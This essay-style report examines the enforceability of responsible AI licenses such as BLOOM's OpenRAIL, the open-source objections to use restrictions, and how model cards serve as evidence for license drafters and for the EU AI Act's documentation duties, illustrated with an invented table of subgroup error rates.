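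Contract claims face a further obstacle in the United States, where federal copyright law can override a private agreement that tries to create rights similar to copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had collected public posts from its site, partly because X was trying to control material it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley think that restrictions on harmful use would fare better than bans on building competing products, because a rule against impersonating people, for example, protects something other than the right to copy. Even so, they would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

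It is also unclear who could sue. In his 2023 commentary *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined BigScience's general-purpose license, which repeats the key wording of paragraph 4.a. That wording requires a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable but doesn't specify who can enforce them. If a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone, the license doesn't make clear whether the victim may sue, whether BigScience may, or whether the company has to.

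Kyle Mitchell compares this with Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio, which was still undecided when *Stronger Together* appeared. The Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, had bought Vizio televisions that contained GPL software, and it sued for the source code as a customer rather than as the software's author. It needed to show that the license was meant to benefit customers like itself. A victim of harassment would need a similar argument under an OpenRAIL, and the drafters could have removed the doubt with a sentence giving victims the right to sue.

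Even BLOOM's licensor is hard to identify, because the license names "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity, and doesn't appoint anyone to act for them.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over terms of this kind, for open or closed models. Some companies had suspended accounts, but a company can do that only on a service it runs. Misuse is also hard to detect. A scanner can find a licensed model in someone's code, but it can't show whether the person uses it to write newsletters or to harass a neighbor.

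The restrictions still have some value because, as Kyle Mitchell points out, a credible legal threat can deter people before anyone sues, at least if they have a reputation or money to lose. A hospital's lawyers would probably take the medical ban seriously. The restrictions are likely to work better on cautious organizations that read licenses than on anonymous harassers, who are a large part of the reason for having them.

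### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers object to use restrictions on principle. The free-software movement holds that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions. A license that forbids certain purposes violates the first of these freedoms. Supporters of RAILs mostly concede this but argue that the restrictions are justified when a general-purpose model can do serious harm. People who publish a model under an OpenRAIL often see the alternatives as not releasing it or releasing it without restrictions.

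The restrictions also cause practical problems. The GPL doesn't let people add restrictions, so a developer whose project includes GPL code may be unable to use an OpenRAIL. Someone who combines models under different RAILs will probably have to follow the strictest terms. Broad clauses also restrict uses that few people would want to stop, as the steganography researcher found with BLOOM's disclosure rule. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage honest research.

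Choosing MIT or Apache 2.0 removes these restrictions but doesn't usually make a model fully open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, published a definition for AI that also asks developers to release their training code and, where possible, their data. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* notes that very few models meet it. Most models under permissive licenses let people use the weights for any purpose but don't include the materials needed to study how developers made them.

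## Model cards as evidence for licenses and regulators

Someone can download a model's weights and run it without learning where it fails. Developers are supposed to record those failures in the model card, so license drafters and regulators can use the card as evidence when they decide what to forbid.

### What the original proposal asked for

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each model. Most of its sections help readers interpret the test results. Under "factors", for example, developers list what might affect the model's performance, such as a person's age, the camera or the lighting. They then list the factors they tested and explain any difference between the two lists. Under "metrics", they explain which errors they counted and why. This choice can be contentious because police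 who search for a face in a crowd want few missed matches, while the people in the crowd want few false ones.

The proposal's main requirement was that developers report results separately for each group. Commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, which people discovered only after the systems were in use. The US Food and Drug Administration had set a precedent in 1998, when it began requiring drug trial results by age, race and gender. Some drugs had been tested only on men, which led to overdoses in women.

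Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups. They cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The court rejected the claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

They demonstrated the format on a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its overall error rates were between 4% and 14%, but when it labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card contains no results by race or skin type because the public dataset had no labels for them, and the card lists this as a limitation.

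A card like this is only as reliable as the people who write it. Mitchell and colleagues conceded this and doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards well enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits.

### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose that a developer releases a model that reads applications for housing benefit and recommends whether to approve them. The model and its figures are invented. The developer tests it on 10,000 people who qualify for the benefit, and it wrongly rejects 4% of them. The same results look very different by group:

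| Applicants | Number tested | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Immigrants under 65 | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Immigrants 65 or over | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

The model rejects most of the older immigrants, but they make up only 2% of the test, so they barely affect the average. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 53% to 67%, and even the low end is terrible.

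A license drafter who saw only the 4% might not write a special clause. With the full table, the drafter could forbid agencies from rejecting anyone on the model's recommendation alone but let them use it to speed up approvals. The drafter would first want to know how often the model approves people who don't qualify, which this test doesn't measure.

A regulator could use the table as grounds to order the developer to fix the model, or to ask an agency that already uses it how many older immigrants it has turned down. Such results also matter in discrimination law. *Stronger Together* connects them to the American doctrine of disparate treatment, which mainly concerns treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact fits better because it covers neutral practices that harm one group more than others. BLOOM's license forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect,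 and anyone trying to enforce that clause would need such evidence.

Developers often can't produce such a table because they don't know who is in their test data, and EU law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends that permission to other AI systems and models, but it doesn't oblige their developers to look for bias.

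### What BLOOM's card reports

Pistilli and her three co-authors all helped write BLOOM's model card. The card is far longer than two pages and describes in detail how the developers built the model, but the evaluation is its weakest part.

In the card, BigScience (2022) names language, type of text, and demographic characteristics such as gender as factors likely to change how BLOOM behaves. But the only results for particular tasks are on writing Python code. BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 57.2% with 100 attempts. The other figures are averages for how well it predicts text.

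According to a warning in the card, this section used to contain many more results, but they were incorrect and had been published without the evaluation group's approval. BigScience was right to remove them. Four years later, in August 2026, the card still lacked the promised corrected results and still listed the estimates of carbon emissions and electricity use as "forthcoming". By then, project members had published a carbon estimate and tests in several languages in separate papers, but the card did not include those results.

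Results by language would have been especially useful. The card opens with the claim that BLOOM can write text in 46 languages that is hardly distinguishable from human writing, but it includes no test results that support this for any of them. It does give the share of training data in some of the smaller languages. Yoruba made up 0.006%, and Chi Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, made up 0.00002%, which is about 300 kilobytes out of 1.6 terabytes, or roughly one short novel. A reader can reasonably guess that BLOOM writes Chi Tumbuka badly, but can't tell from the card how badly.

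The list of risks is similarly limited. BigScience warns that BLOOM may produce stereotypes, hateful language and false information, but doesn't estimate how often. Such warnings can justify a broad ban on high-stakes uses, but a drafter can't use them to decide how well a retrained model would have to perform to be exempt.

### The forecast and the final law

In 2023, *Stronger Together* found "virtually no requirements for technical documentation" of AI systems. Pistilli and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to change this. They predicted that developers would use the model-card format to comply with the Act, especially Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV. They also predicted that lawmakers probably wouldn't change the documentation requirements much before adopting the Act.

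They were right that the requirements would survive. The Act took effect in August 2024, although most of its duties start later:

| What the developer must document | Who receives the information | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and public benefits (Annex III) | Authorities, and organizations that use the system | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | Authorities, and organizations that use the system | 2 August 2028 |
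| General-purpose models | Authorities on request, and developers who build on the model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |

For high-risk systems, Article 11 and Annex IV require a technical file that covers the design, training data, tests, human oversight, risk management and plans for monitoring after release. Article 13 requires instructions for the organizations that will use the system. These instructions are the closest thing in the Act to a model card, since they cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also include its performance for particular groups, which was the central idea of the original model card proposal.

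A model card could supply part of this, but it couldn't replace the technical file, which is much broader and which the developer doesn't have to publish. The duties also fall on whoever provides the finished system. *Stronger Together* distinguishes a deployed system from an artifact such as a model, but doesn't apply this distinction in its forecast. If a company builds the housing-benefit tool on someone else's language model, it has to write the file. The language model's card may help, but it can't show how the finished tool treats older immigrants.

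Nobody has yet had to comply with the articles that Pistilli and colleagues named. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Even after the new dates, systems already on the market by then generally won't have to meet the requirements unless companies significantly change their design. The amendment that postponed the rules also simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

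### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The documentation duties already in force are in a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other developers build them into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains which models and developers the rules cover in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, the Commission counts a model that generates text as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ computing operations.

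A regulator could apply this test to BLOOM using only its model card. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. BLOOM has about 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

The law now requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. Their technical documentation must also include the model's license and any acceptable-use policy, legal restrictions that BLOOM's developers included in its model card voluntarily.

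The Act requires evaluation results only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category. BLOOM was trained with far fewer. A developer of an ordinary general-purpose model could therefore satisfy the documentation rules without providing any evaluation results, including the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues most wanted.

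The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, puts the required information into a single Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items are for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and developers who build on the model. It resembles a model card, but companies don't have to publish it. A company can rely on the Code to help show that it has complied, although following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

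Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a formal request with false or misleading information. These fines partly address the weakness that Mitchell and colleagues identified, because they give developers a reason not to mislead regulators, but they don't give the public a way to check the answers.

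### The exemption for open models

The Act exempts free and open-source models from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers must release the model under a license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against an OpenRAIL meeting the license condition, and the answer affects how much work the license's user has to do. BLOOM's license permits access, use, modification and distribution for nearly every purpose. The Act's preamble also lets an open-source license require people to pass on the same or comparable terms, which is roughly what an OpenRAIL does with its restrictions. But use restrictions conflict with the established meaning of "free and open-source". This argument seems stronger, because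 the Act uses the term without mentioning an exception for responsible AI licenses.

The European Commission explains in its guidelines when it will apply the exemption. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a developer would be unwise to rely on an OpenRAIL without checking each restriction against them. Apache 2.0 has no use restrictions to check, which gives developers of general-purpose models another reason to drop theirs.

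The exemption has limited value. Developers who qualify don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities and other developers, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. But they all still need a policy for complying with copyright law, and they must publish a summary of their training data. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that developers with models already on the market have until August 2027 to publish the summary. A project that writes a thorough model card would have done much of the exempted work anyway.

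The exemption has a mixed effect on the paper's forecast. Many of the open projects that *Stronger Together* is about lose a legal reason to document their models. But they must still publish information about the model's architecture and use to qualify for the exemption, and a model card is the obvious place for it.

### What developers write in practice

Most model cards are much less informative than BLOOM's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card. The median card was about 238 words long. A few very long cards, including one of 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436.

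When developers fine-tune a model and release a new version, its card also tends to be shorter and to contain more templated or automatically generated text. This loss of information matters because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so the original card may no longer describe it well. BigScience recommended that anyone who fine-tuned BLOOM publish an updated card, and BigCode made this a license condition.

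The AI Act will have little effect on most of these cards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For BLOOM, that would be about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, far more than a hobbyist or a small company is likely to use.

Model cards are particularly incomplete about training data. In August 2025, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 136,890 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) had cards that listed their training datasets in the structured data field, while 29.6% had cards that listed the model they were based on. Some developers describe their data elsewhere in the card, so the 7.1% figure understates disclosure, but software that checks licenses or traces a faulty dataset depends on the structured field. In their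 later study of license loss, Jewitt and colleagues urge developers to fill in that field and record each dataset's license, which Hugging Face already allows.

Longer cards often lack the most useful test results too. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that developers who filled in the evaluation section tended to report averages over a whole test set. Only 37.8% of these sections described the test data. In the housing-benefit example, an agency reading a typical card would therefore see the 4% but not the 60%, and might not be able to tell whether the test included any older immigrants.
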